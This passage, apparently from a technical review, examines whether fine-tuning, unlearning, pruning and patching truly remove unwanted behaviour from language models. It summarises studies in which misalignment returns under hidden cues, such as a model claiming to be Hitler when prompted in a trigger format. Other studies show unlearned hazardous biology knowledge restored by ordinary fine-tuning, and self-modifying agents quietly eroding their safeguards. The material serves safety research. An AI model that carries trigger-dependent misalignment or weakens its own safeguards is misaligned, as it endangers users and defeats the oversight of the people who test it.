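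## Is a removed behaviour gone, or does it return under other conditions?

Tests after each removal round cover one set of weights and one collection of inputs. If a round has deleted a behaviour, the improvement should carry over to other inputs and survive later training. A behaviour that was only suppressed may return when a user rewords a request or someone fine-tunes the model, and experiments have shown both. A risk bound based on a test that found no unsafe behaviour does not cover reworded requests or later fine-tuning.

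### Why a clean test cannot tell suppression from deletion

If one copy of the medical model never learned an outdated dosing table, and another learned it but was then fine-tuned to answer from the current table, both could answer three million test queries safely. Each would then get the same upper bound of about one in a million on its rate of unsafe answers. The test can't distinguish the two copies because it records only answers, and theirs do not differ on these queries.

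Fine-tuning can stop a model from producing something long before the model loses the ability to understand it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language that has several equivalent ways to write each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon almost stopped writing the other half, but when an excluded form appeared earlier in a text, they still treated it like its permitted synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps, as random changes to the weights accumulated. The researchers found a similar delay in a model that had learned two languages and then received further training in only one.

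A removal round normally ends soon after tests stop detecting the unwanted behaviour. In these experiments, a round that ended then would leave the model still able to process everything it had stopped producing. Much longer training would eventually erase that ability too, but through random drift, which doesn't target the unwanted behaviour and might also damage other abilities.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of models after unlearning. The classifiers could still identify the texts the models were supposed to have forgotten, even when the models passed the usual tests of their outputs. Models that retained more of this information were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. But a signal that a classifier can detect may never affect a model's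 answers, so these results do not measure the risk itself.

Evidence also suggests that old behaviour causes some of the remaining failures. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied models that had learned to imitate the safety reasoning of other models. When these models gave unsafe answers, their internal signals were closer to those of the original model than when they gave safe ones. Sampling eight answers and keeping the one least like the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark.

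Even pruning, which sets weights to zero, left a model's processing of harmful requests almost unchanged in one study. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights in Mistral-7B that contributed more to unsafe answers than to safe ones, and removed them step by step until about 3% of the model's weights were gone. Unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.17% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 2.33%), while refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. The pruned model mainly became less likely to begin an unsafe answer and more likely to begin a refusal.

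Four kinds of attack, which had succeeded 46% to 54% of the time, still succeeded 0.67% to 21.8% of the time. The 21.8% rate is about nine times the upper end of the confidence interval. That interval is valid for plain requests like those in the test, but not for requests reworded to get around the refusal.

### How much risk a cue can hide

Suppose a suppressed behaviour returns when a query contains a certain cue, such as a format, a topic or a phrase. If a share w of all queries contain the cue, the average risk is

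R = w · q_cue + (1 − w) · q_rest

Here q_cue is the average risk of queries with the cue, and q_rest is the average risk of all other queries. A test whose queries all lack the cue bounds only q_rest.

For example, the developers of the medical model might correct its dosing errors with examples written as chat messages. Three million test queries in the same style without an error then bound q_rest at one in a million. But one query in 1,000 includes a ward note pasted in by a nurse, and the model still gives a wrong dose for 5% of these. The ward notes contribute 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 in a million, so the total risk could be 51 in a million. If the developers know how common ward notes are but have never tested any, q_cue could be 100%, so they can claim only that the risk is below about 1,001 in a million.

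Testing the model on a random sample of three million real queries would reveal the problem, since about 3,000 would be ward notes and the model would give a wrong dose for about 150 of those. But the estimate depends on the current value of w, the share of queries written as ward notes. If a hospital connects the model to its records and sends every question as a ward note, w becomes 1 and the risk rises to 5%, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

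### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The trained models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to reduce misalignment. Developers can mix harmless examples into the training data, train the model on harmless examples afterwards, or add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable (an "inoculation prompt"). Training on harmless examples afterwards most resembles a removal round.

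The researchers asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code. This instruction was the cue because it resembled the insecure-code training data.

When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue and 22.3% of the time with it. At these rates, if more than about 1.8% of queries contained the cue, those queries would produce most of the misaligned answers. With 90% insecure code, the rate without the cue was still below 0.4%, so the standard test barely reflected how much insecure code was in the training data.

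A topic can also be a cue. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on data in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues tested later correction by training GPT-4o first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero without the cue and to 0.41% with it, about ten times as high. GPT-4o without any of this training gave none. The tenfold difference is a rough estimate, because 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers (800 from each of three training runs).

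The correction clearly worked in both settings. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone, Dubiński and colleagues cite rates of 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoke coding. A fall to 0.41% is very large, even if the prompts were not exactly the same. But developers who tested only without the cue would underestimate the risk with it, and they could not tell by how much.

Training with an inoculation prompt can make the behaviour more common when the prompt is present again. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without an inoculation prompt in training, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers. With one, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers included the inoculation prompt in the test, the rate rose to nearly 100%.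 Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back in some models, so it would be hard to list every cue in advance.

These experiments all used small-scale fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

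### Corrections that include the context

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) attributes the effect to a misleading correlation in the training data. If every example about medicine contains a bad answer and the good answers are all about other subjects, the model can learn to misbehave whenever medicine comes up. Adding more good answers about other subjects does not remove the correlation.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine, and then asked it general questions. For the cue, they put a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field before the question. The table gives the share of misaligned answers without and with this cue:

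| Safety examples added to the training data | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% / 63.4% | 37.7% / 69.5% | 34.4% / 75.3% |
| General examples | 1.9% / 18.9% | 2.9% / 41.9% | 5.6% / 58.2% |
| General examples, half with a sentence from the bad-advice data | 1.2% / 2.6% | 1.7% / 6.1% | 6.0% / 12.8% |

General safety examples lowered the rate in every column, but far less when the cue was present. For the last row, Mai and Kaczér put sentences from the bad-advice prompts before ordinary safety requests and left the good answers unchanged. Repeating safety examples without an added sentence brought no improvement, while adding sentences from everyday conversations instead had about three quarters of the effect.

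For a removal round, this suggests that corrections should include the contexts in which the failures occurred. The developers of the medical model, for example, should train on ward notes with correct doses as well as on chat messages. Given the remaining 12.8%, this may not be enough, and the method covers only cues that appear in the training prompts. It is also designed to leave behaviour on the narrow task unchanged, so the model still gave bad answers to 98.6% of direct medical questions, which developers would have to correct separately.

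Fine-tuning on good examples can also cause failures in a new context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were all appropriate in their original context, then tested them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. In tests about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. Testing a corrected model only on the kind of query that the corrections cover would miss these failures.

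### Forgotten facts under new wording

Unlearning is supposed to delete what a model learned from certain data, so the natural comparison is a model retrained without that data. Retraining is usually too expensive, but Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made it affordable by teaching invented facts to nine small models. In each of 45 training runs, they applied several unlearning methods and compared the results with a model trained the same way without those facts.

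A common test of whether a fact has been removed compares the model with one that never learned it, using the same phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung reworded the questions and found that models that did well on this test still held the facts. On average, their score for the correct answer differed by 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17 in probability, from the score expected of a model that had never learned it. The paraphrase test rejected 77% to 87% of the models from methods that train against particular phrasings. Methods that alter the weights more directly worked better across phrasings but damaged facts that the models were supposed to keep.

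Users seldom repeat the exact phrasings from the training data. In the formula for R, any other wording counts as the cue, so w is close to 1, and a bound from the trained phrasings covers almost none of users' queries.

Testing with new phrasings is a much better check, but passing it does not establish that the knowledge was deleted. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% were close enough to the level of a model that never learned it to count as equivalent. Yang and Yeung also tried lowering the scores of the words in the forbidden answers, which leaves the knowledge intact. In 12 of the 45 runs, the resulting model passed every test based only on its outputs, and no finite set of queries can rule out all such cases.

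### Fine-tuning after the test

Even a test that covered every wording would not cover later changes to the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tends to bring back what a model has unlearned. Ideally, the same fine-tuning would not teach the deleted data to a model that had never seen it.

One possible explanation, from *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that unlearning makes the forbidden answers less likely but leaves the structure behind them intact. Training on related text can then make those answers more likely again, even if the text contains none of them. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. In experiments with small networks, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that unrelated training can restore an erased concept, largely by reversing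 the change that erased it.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured the effect in much larger models. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of potentially hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The model Intern-S2 initially scored 83.4%. Its score fell to 37.4% after the researchers applied a standard unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's internal signals for hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping those for other text roughly the same.

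They next fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. The score rose to 82.0%, undoing about 97% of the reduction, although the training was not intended to restore the knowledge. Routine further training would therefore have invalidated any bound based on the score of 37.4%.

### Removable experts

Jin and colleagues also propose REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that developers can remove. It works with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each word piece, a router selects a few experts in each layer, such as eight out of 256 in Intern-S2.

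REX adds eight new experts to each layer, initially copied from the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the corresponding group. The developers then remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model. They can release this reduced model and keep the complete one for authorised users.

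| Version of Intern-S2 | WMDP-Bio before ordinary fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| RMU alone | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| REX, new experts attached during fine-tuning and removed afterwards | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| REX, new experts removed before fine-tuning | 29.6% | 64.6% |

The 55.0% score applies to developers who still have the new experts. During fine-tuning, these experts absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that returns, and the developers then remove the experts and the knowledge in them. The last row, with a score of 64.6%, applies to a hospital that downloads the reduced model and fine-tunes it.

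Cutting out the new experts without applying RMU left a score of 64.3%, almost the same as the 64.6% after both steps and fine-tuning. Qwen3.5, another of the three models in the study, shows the same pattern, with 62.9% and 63.0%. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU but not the effect of cutting out the experts. The third model, Gemma 4, did better, with 70.2% after cutting alone and 55.7% after both steps and fine-tuning.

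Physical removal therefore seems to last longer than suppression, but it removed only part of the knowledge in these models. Results also depend on the subject. On a similar test of cybersecurity knowledge, Intern-S2 scored 26.3% after REX and only 29.8% after fine-tuning with the new experts attached. A developer can base a bound on tests run after the last fine-tuning run and the final removal, but that bound no longer holds once someone else fine-tunes the released model.

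### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid having to delete hazardous knowledge if the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering potentially hazardous biology out of the training text. In one version, they flagged documents by keyword, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, without measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

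Models trained on data filtered to remove an unwanted subject resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about that subject. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the methods that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training. But filtering cannot be used as an ordinary removal round, because developers must know the unwanted subject before training begins. If a test later reveals another one, they have to train a new model.

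A model's measured resistance to relearning also depends on how researchers test it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters, then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only 100,000 word pieces, about the length of a novel, when filtering was the only safeguard. It needed 150,000 when RMU was also applied after training.

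Their own method raised the figure to 2.09 million by adding, every 50 steps during the original training, one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The numbers are not directly comparable with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who used larger models and asked questions about a different subject. A bound meant to survive fine-tuning must therefore specify the measure of success as well as the kind of training. Even then, the experiments cover only the training methods the researchers tried, so another method might restore the knowledge sooner.

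O'Brien and colleagues also found that models trained on filtered data could still answer from hazardous text in the prompt, such as web search results. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. If the developers of the medical model test it without a search tool and later add one, the original bound does not cover answers that use the search results.

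## Does one removal undo or weaken another?

Fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back a behaviour that a model had stopped showing, and a removal round is often a form of fine-tuning. If training the medical model on combinations of medicines brings back some of its dosing errors, a new test that covers only combinations won't reveal them.

Experiments have found that removing one behaviour can bring back another that was removed earlier. In other cases the earlier behaviour does not return, but the model gets steadily worse at everything else.

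### Three safety patches on one model

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to one safety correction when others follow. Each correction is a patch, a block of 50 trained vectors placed in front of the user's text. A language model converts each word piece into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, so the patch works like a short instruction whose numbers come directly from training instead of from words. For Llama-2-7B, a patch adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training first teaches the patched model to imitate a safer reference model, and then to prefer that model's answers to the original model's unsafe ones.

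The three patches targeted toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, in that order. To measure toxicity, Arif and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 120 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests handled safely |
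|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 70% | not reported |
| One patch, trained on the three risks in turn | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Three patches, placed one after another | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Average of three separate patches | 99% | 56% | 8% |

The toxicity patch lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points, but training the same patch further on the other two risks raised it again by 42 points. If every prompt carried the same risk, the query risk would have risen from about 2.2% to 7.3%. The 43% toxic rate before this further training was already fairly high, since a toxicity patch for the same model reached 12.5% in another test. The experiment also covered only one order of risks, so it is unclear whether toxicity is unusually easy to bring back or whether the first correction is always weakened most.

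Training one patch three times changes the same 50 vectors each time, so some overwriting is unsurprising. The result for three patches in a row is more troubling, because the researchers froze each finished patch before training the next. The toxicity patch, trained first, never changed, but the model processes all the vectors together, and the later ones altered its effect. Freezing a patch is therefore not enough to preserve what it does.

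Averaging separately trained patches failed almost completely. Two patches may work through very different vectors, and there is no reason the point halfway between them should do anything useful. The model scored 8% on harmful requests with the averaged patch and 10% with no patch, a difference of about two requests out of 77. Merging probably had no effect here, rather than making the model less safe.

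The usual remedy for overwriting is replay, which mixes examples from earlier rounds into later training. Arif and colleagues tested it by correcting a model for toxicity and then for bias. The toxic rate rose from 43% to 58% both with and without replay, though replay made the text more fluent and reduced the share of sentences with gendered words from 9% to 3%. Arif and colleagues suggest that a better choice of replayed examples might help. In the test with three patches in a row, the toxic rate still reached 93% with replay.

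The bias patch on its own lowered the toxic rate to zero. However, the text became highly repetitive, with a repetition score of 0.58 compared with 0.04, and Arif and colleagues do not count this as a real improvement. Developers who looked only at the toxic rate could have concluded that the patch had fixed toxicity as well as bias.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

In continual unlearning, developers process a series of deletion requests on the same model, for example as users close their accounts. Lin, Dong and colleagues studied this in *CATA* (2026) using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They removed its ability to recognise five kinds of animals, one after another. For each animal, they fine-tuned the original model on pictures of it, recorded how each weight changed, and reversed that change to get what is called a task vector.

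The simplest way to combine the requests is to average their task vectors. With this method, the model's accuracy on tailed frogs fell from 64% to zero after the first removal and stayed there after the next two. It then rose to 4% after the fourth removal and 16% after the fifth, although none of the later requests concerned frogs. The standard test set has 50 images per class, so 16% is eight images.

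Lin and colleagues attribute the return to conflicting updates. All the classes depend on the same weights, so if removing frogs requires raising a certain weight and removing spiders requires lowering it, the two changes partly cancel. For each weight, their method, CATA, compares the total upward change with the total downward change, discards the changes in the direction with the smaller total, and averages the rest. After five removals, accuracy was zero for the first four animals and 2% for the fifth. However, accuracy on the classes the model was supposed to keep fell from 59.4% to 54.3%, compared with a fall to 57.8% under plain averaging.

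Weak removal, as well as conflict, could explain part of the recovery in accuracy on frogs. Averaging five task vectors applies each one at a fifth of its strength, while CATA divides only by the number of changes that agree. With plain averaging, accuracy on the fifth animal was still 34% just after the model had been made to forget it. Weak removal seems a more likely cause of that figure than conflict.

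CATA also did less well in another test, with a larger version of CLIP and everyday categories. Accuracy on pictures of beds fell from 90% to zero, but rose to 26% when the researchers removed crabs. It stayed at 24% to 25% for the next two rounds and dropped to 4% after the fifth. The paper's measure of returning knowledge shows a rise of only four points, because it compares each class's accuracy just after its removal with its accuracy at the end. Developers who released a new version after every round would have released three in a row that could recognise about a quarter of the beds.

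### Damage that grows with each request

With language models, the main problem in these studies is the loss of general ability. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, made a small model forget five groups of four invented authors. One standard method is negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers but pushes less hard as they become rarer. They combined it with continued training on text the model should keep. The model's general score fell as follows:

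| Requests processed | General score | Loss from the latest request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.125 |

Every request covered the same number of authors, yet the fifth did three times as much damage as the first. Wuerkaixi and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the requests. Removing the first authors also lowers the probability of the model's answers about the later ones, so those authors are already partly removed when their own requests arrive. Applying the removal at full strength then removes too much. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove, in a simple mathematical model with two related sets of data, that the second removal changes the weights more if the first has already taken place.

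The standard training loss can make this worse. It is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model assigns to the target text, and its slope contains the factor 1/p. If an earlier removal has lowered p, the next update may therefore be larger, even though there is less left to remove. The developers of the medical model could have this problem when they remove outdated dosing tables for one painkiller after another, because the tables share much of their wording.

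To limit the damage, Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose a method called ALKN. It sets weaker training targets for text that the model has partly forgotten, encourages each request to change different weights, and slows training on weights that earlier requests have changed. After five requests, the general score was 0.453 instead of 0.184. But when Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) applied ALKN to a different small model in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, with two authors per request, the model's general score fell from 0.599 to 0.004 over five requests. They argue that using different weights for each request doesn't separate the effects, because the whole network processes every input.

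Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, continued for much longer, with up to 300 requests involving personal, copyrighted and harmful text. They score forgetting and general usefulness by comparing the model with one that never trained on the deleted texts, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. A forgetting score of zero can mean that the model has forgotten far too much. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B:

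| Method | Forgetting after 60 and 300 requests | Usefulness after 60 and 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PISCES | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.71 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, with no lower limit. PISCES is an editing method that changes only a small part of the model at a time. After 300 requests, the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 66% to 25.6%, even though small edits might seem less likely to interfere with each other. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25%.

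Xu and colleagues blame part of the damage on words that many requests share. A request to forget "My name is Alice" and another to forget "My name is Bob" both make "my name is" less likely. After enough requests, the model can no longer use these common words properly. Their method, FIT, therefore filters out repeated passages. For each request, it also chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most.

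The paper's own experiments suggest that shared words are a fairly small part of the problem, and that adjusting the strength of each removal matters much more than avoiding repetition. Without the filter, the final forgetting score fell from 0.73 to 0.66 and usefulness from 0.71 to 0.63. When the same unlearning method was used for every request instead, the scores fell to 0.14 and 0.07.

A loss of general ability can also raise the residual risk. If the medical model can no longer match two names for the same drug, it may recommend a double dose, even though every earlier correction still works.

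### Updates that leave earlier removals unchanged

Belieni and colleagues propose a method with a mathematical guarantee, called Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP). It relies on the way a layer of the network works. The layer receives a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a table of weights W. If an update changes the table by ΔW, the result changes by ΔW · x. The layer therefore responds to an old input exactly as before if

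ΔW · x = 0

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the texts from an earlier request use only the first. Later updates can then change the weights for the second input as much as they like without affecting those texts. In a real layer, the old texts use combinations of many inputs. COP stores the main directions of these combinations as the columns of a table V and replaces each proposed update G with

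G · (I − VVᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The formula removes the part of the update that would act on the stored directions. The method stores only V, so developers don't have to keep the deleted texts.

Belieni and colleagues prove that if every layer input of an old text lies within the stored directions, the model's output on that text stays exactly the same after any number of later updates. The proof requires that all trainable weights belong to layers of this kind and that the restriction apply to the final weight change. The guarantee covers the texts in the earlier request but not a paraphrase, which can produce different inputs at every layer. A developer who has shown that the model answers 40 dosing questions correctly could preserve those 40 answers, but preserving a bound on all dosing questions would require directions that cover all of them.

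In their experiments the guarantee holds only approximately, because they store at most 256 directions per layer for each request and the training software modifies the updates after the projection. The method still prevented much of the damage. The original model's general score was 0.599, and after five requests it was:

| Unlearning method | Without COP | With COP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 |
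| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.463 | 0.517 |

These results are weaker evidence on whether COP stops removed knowledge from returning, because little returned on average even without it. The forgetting scores, which covered all requests so far, did not get noticeably worse over time without COP. The trade-off also varied with the model. On a larger model, COP raised the final general score with NPO from 0.456 to 0.571, but it also raised the overlap between the model's answers and the deleted ones from 0.21 to 0.33.

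The method can also run out of directions to reserve. Most layers in the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, have 2,048 inputs, and therefore 2,048 directions. If every request reserved the full 256, eight requests would reserve them all, and the ninth could not change those layers. Developers can reserve fewer directions per request, but this weakens the protection. The tests ended after five requests, so they do not show how well the method would work over dozens.

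### Rules kept outside the weights

Developers can avoid changing the main model. Belieni and colleagues describe one method, CURaTE, which stores the deletion requests and refuses any query that a separate program classifies as similar to one of them. Another method, O³, trains a small set of additional weights to suppress the unwanted answers, and a detector sets how strongly those weights are applied to each query.

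Adding a rule that can only trigger refusals may turn an answer into a refusal, but not the reverse. If refusals count as safe and the older rules stay in force, the new rule therefore cannot raise the residual risk for any fixed population of queries. An earlier upper bound on that risk remains valid, whereas a change to the weights can invalidate it.

The drawback is needless refusals, which add up in the same way. If each rule wrongly blocks one in 10,000 harmless queries, 1,000 rules could block up to 10% of them. A refusal by the medical model may itself be dangerous, in which case the argument fails. These rules also leave the information in the weights, so they offer no protection once someone can download the model and run it without the rules.

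O³ lacks this property because all requests share the same additional weights and can still interfere with each other. Its results also depend heavily on the detector. In the test with invented authors, Belieni and colleagues found that O³ kept the smaller model's general score at 0.576, close to the original 0.599. But the model could still reproduce 84% of the word pieces in the deleted answers, compared with 97% before unlearning. They suspect that the detector missed many relevant questions. When the requests concerned real people, O³ did suppress the answers, but the general score of the model used in that test fell from 0.497 to 0.062. In the long series of requests by Xu and colleagues, O³'s forgetting score fell from 0.93 after 60 requests to 0.64 after 300.

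### Repairs that harm neighbouring answers

A repair can also damage harmless answers that resemble the unsafe one. *PatchBench* (2026) examines this for activation patching, which changes a model's internal signals to correct a particular failure. The benchmark collects prompts that get past a specific model's safety training, and tests each repair on harmful variants of the prompt and on harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. For the medical model, the harmful prompt might be a request for a dose of paracetamol that would kill someone without being noticed, and a similar harmless prompt might be a question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.

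The repairs often worked well on the harmful variants, but they could make answers to similar harmless prompts much worse, even when the MMLU score barely changed. *PatchBench* therefore describes some of these repairs as broad suppression of the area around the failure.

A general exam is a poor way to detect such damage because it contains few of the affected questions. If one exam question in 500 concerns overdoses and the repair ruins every answer to them, the total score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. A repair with wider effects can also cause uneven losses across subjects, which the average does not show. Arif and colleagues found that a toxicity patch lowered the overall exam score of the model Aya-23 from 50.8% to 43.6%. Its score on computer security fell from 66% to 52%, while Llama-3-8B lost nothing on that subject.

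This damage can cause further interference between rounds. Developers who notice that the medical model now refuses worried parents will probably train it to answer them. That training uses prompts very close to the harmful one, so it may weaken the original repair. Testing both kinds of neighbour after every round would reveal this, and training on both together, as in ReSI, may prevent some of it.

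### Safeguards that disappear without a failed test

Some systems have several safeguards against the same harm. The medical model might have learned to ask for a child's weight, its standing instructions might tell it to do so, and an external filter might block any dose that is too high for a child. If each safeguard is enough on its own, a later change can destroy one without causing any wrong doses.

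*Masked Erosion* (2026) examines this problem in AI agents that modify their own set-up and keep a change if it passes an acceptance test. The paper counts a version of the agent as protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of test tasks. The margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would push the harm rate above that threshold. With three safeguards that are each sufficient alone, the margin is three. Losing one reduces the margin to two, but the agent still passes.

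A direct comparison of the old and new versions is unlikely to reveal the loss. Suppose auditors run both on the same k tasks and look for harm that only the new version causes. If the new version's harm rate is still at most 5%, the probability of finding such a case is at most

1 − 0.95^k

For four tasks, this is 19%. If losing the safeguard causes new harm in 0.8% of tasks, the auditors need about 200 tasks for an 80% chance of seeing it. A check that only tests whether the harm rate is below 5% will pass the new version however many tasks it includes, because the rate really is below 5%.

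The same could happen in removal rounds. Fine-tuning in the fourth round might erase the medical model's habit of asking for a child's weight, while the instructions and the filter still prevent wrong doses in tests. A year later, an engineer shortens the instructions and changes the filter, and the system starts giving wrong doses. The bound from the fourth round was correct for the complete system at the time, but it did not show how little protection remained.

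*Masked Erosion* points out that the margin depends on how a version behaves with parts of it removed. Developers therefore have to switch off safeguards and test what is left. For the medical model, three further tests would show whether each safeguard is still sufficient alone. By the rule of three, each test needs about 60 clean queries for a threshold of 5%, but about three million for a threshold of one in a million. Switching off a filter or deleting an instruction is also much easier than isolating a habit that fine-tuning has spread across the weights.

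## Why can the bounds for separate removals not be added up?

Suppose the developers of the medical model have completed 30 removal rounds, each for a different type of failure. After each round, they tested the new model on three million fresh queries, looking only for the type they had just removed, and found no cases. Each test supports an upper confidence bound of one in a million on the rate of that type in the model tested. Adding the 30 bounds does not show that the final model fails on at most 30 queries in a million.

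The bounds cannot be added up because they describe different models. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures tend to occur together. But this rule, the union bound, requires all the probabilities to describe the same model. The first bound describes the model after round one, which the developers replaced in round two, and only the thirtieth describes the model that patients will use.

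Let rᵢ(j) be the rate of failure type i in the model after round j. The tests limit the sum

r₁(1) + r₂(2) + … + r₃₀(30)

but the developers need a limit on

r₁(30) + r₂(30) + … + r₃₀(30)

The two sums share only their last term. Every other rate may have changed since it was tested. In the experiment by Arif and colleagues, for example, two further corrections raised the toxic rate from 43% to 85%. Bishop and Bloomfield can add up the contributions of separate faults in the N/(eT) bound only because they assume that removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged. Neither sum covers types of failure that the developers never tested for.

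### Redundancy, inhibition and masking

Suppose the medical model gives a wrong dose for a child in 0.1% of queries, and that either an outdated dosing table in the model's memory or a tendency to repeat the adult dose is enough to cause the error. Removing either one alone leaves the rate at 0.1%, but removing both brings it to zero. The separate results therefore underestimate the effect of removing both, and the developers may discard two removals that would have worked together.

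Redundant safeguards can cause the opposite error, making the sum of the separate bounds too low. If one removal destroys the model's habit of asking for a child's weight and another destroys its check of the maximum dose, neither adds any failures by itself. Together, they may raise the failure rate from zero to 0.1%.

Inhibition means that the removed part was suppressing another behaviour. Suppose the model has a strong habit of recommending the standard adult dose of a single drug. The habit causes wrong doses in 0.4% of queries, but it also keeps the model from suggesting a second medicine, so dangerous combinations occur in only 0.01%. The developers measure the combinations in one round and remove the habit in the next. Wrong doses fall to 0.01%, but dangerous combinations rise to 1%. Adding the two test results gives 0.02%, about a fiftieth of the true rate of 1.01%. Although the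 removal reduced wrong doses, it more than doubled the total failure rate, which had been 0.41%.

Masking depends on what users do. Suppose 10% of users ask for a week's treatment plan and the model tells them to take 40 tablets on the first day. They see that this is absurd and give up. If they had continued, half would have received a plan for the remaining days that included a double dose, which is easy to overlook. Nobody continues, so the second failure has a rate of zero. Once the developers correct the first day, 5% of all users receive the double dose.

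| Case | Rate that the separate tests suggest | Actual rate after all removals |
|---|---|---|
| Two redundant causes | 0.1% | 0% |
| Two redundant safeguards | 0% | 0.1% |
| Inhibition | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| Masking | 0% | 5% |

Developers who look for every type of failure after each round can catch inhibition and masking as soon as they occur, but not the loss of the first of two redundant safeguards.

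### Do release bounds cover hidden defects?

Masking, where one defect hides another, complicates the Good-Turing estimate s/n, the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas claim that the hidden defects are "bounded automatically". They compare a defect to a closed door. Only users who reach the door could reach anything behind it, so the defects behind it cannot affect more users than the door does.

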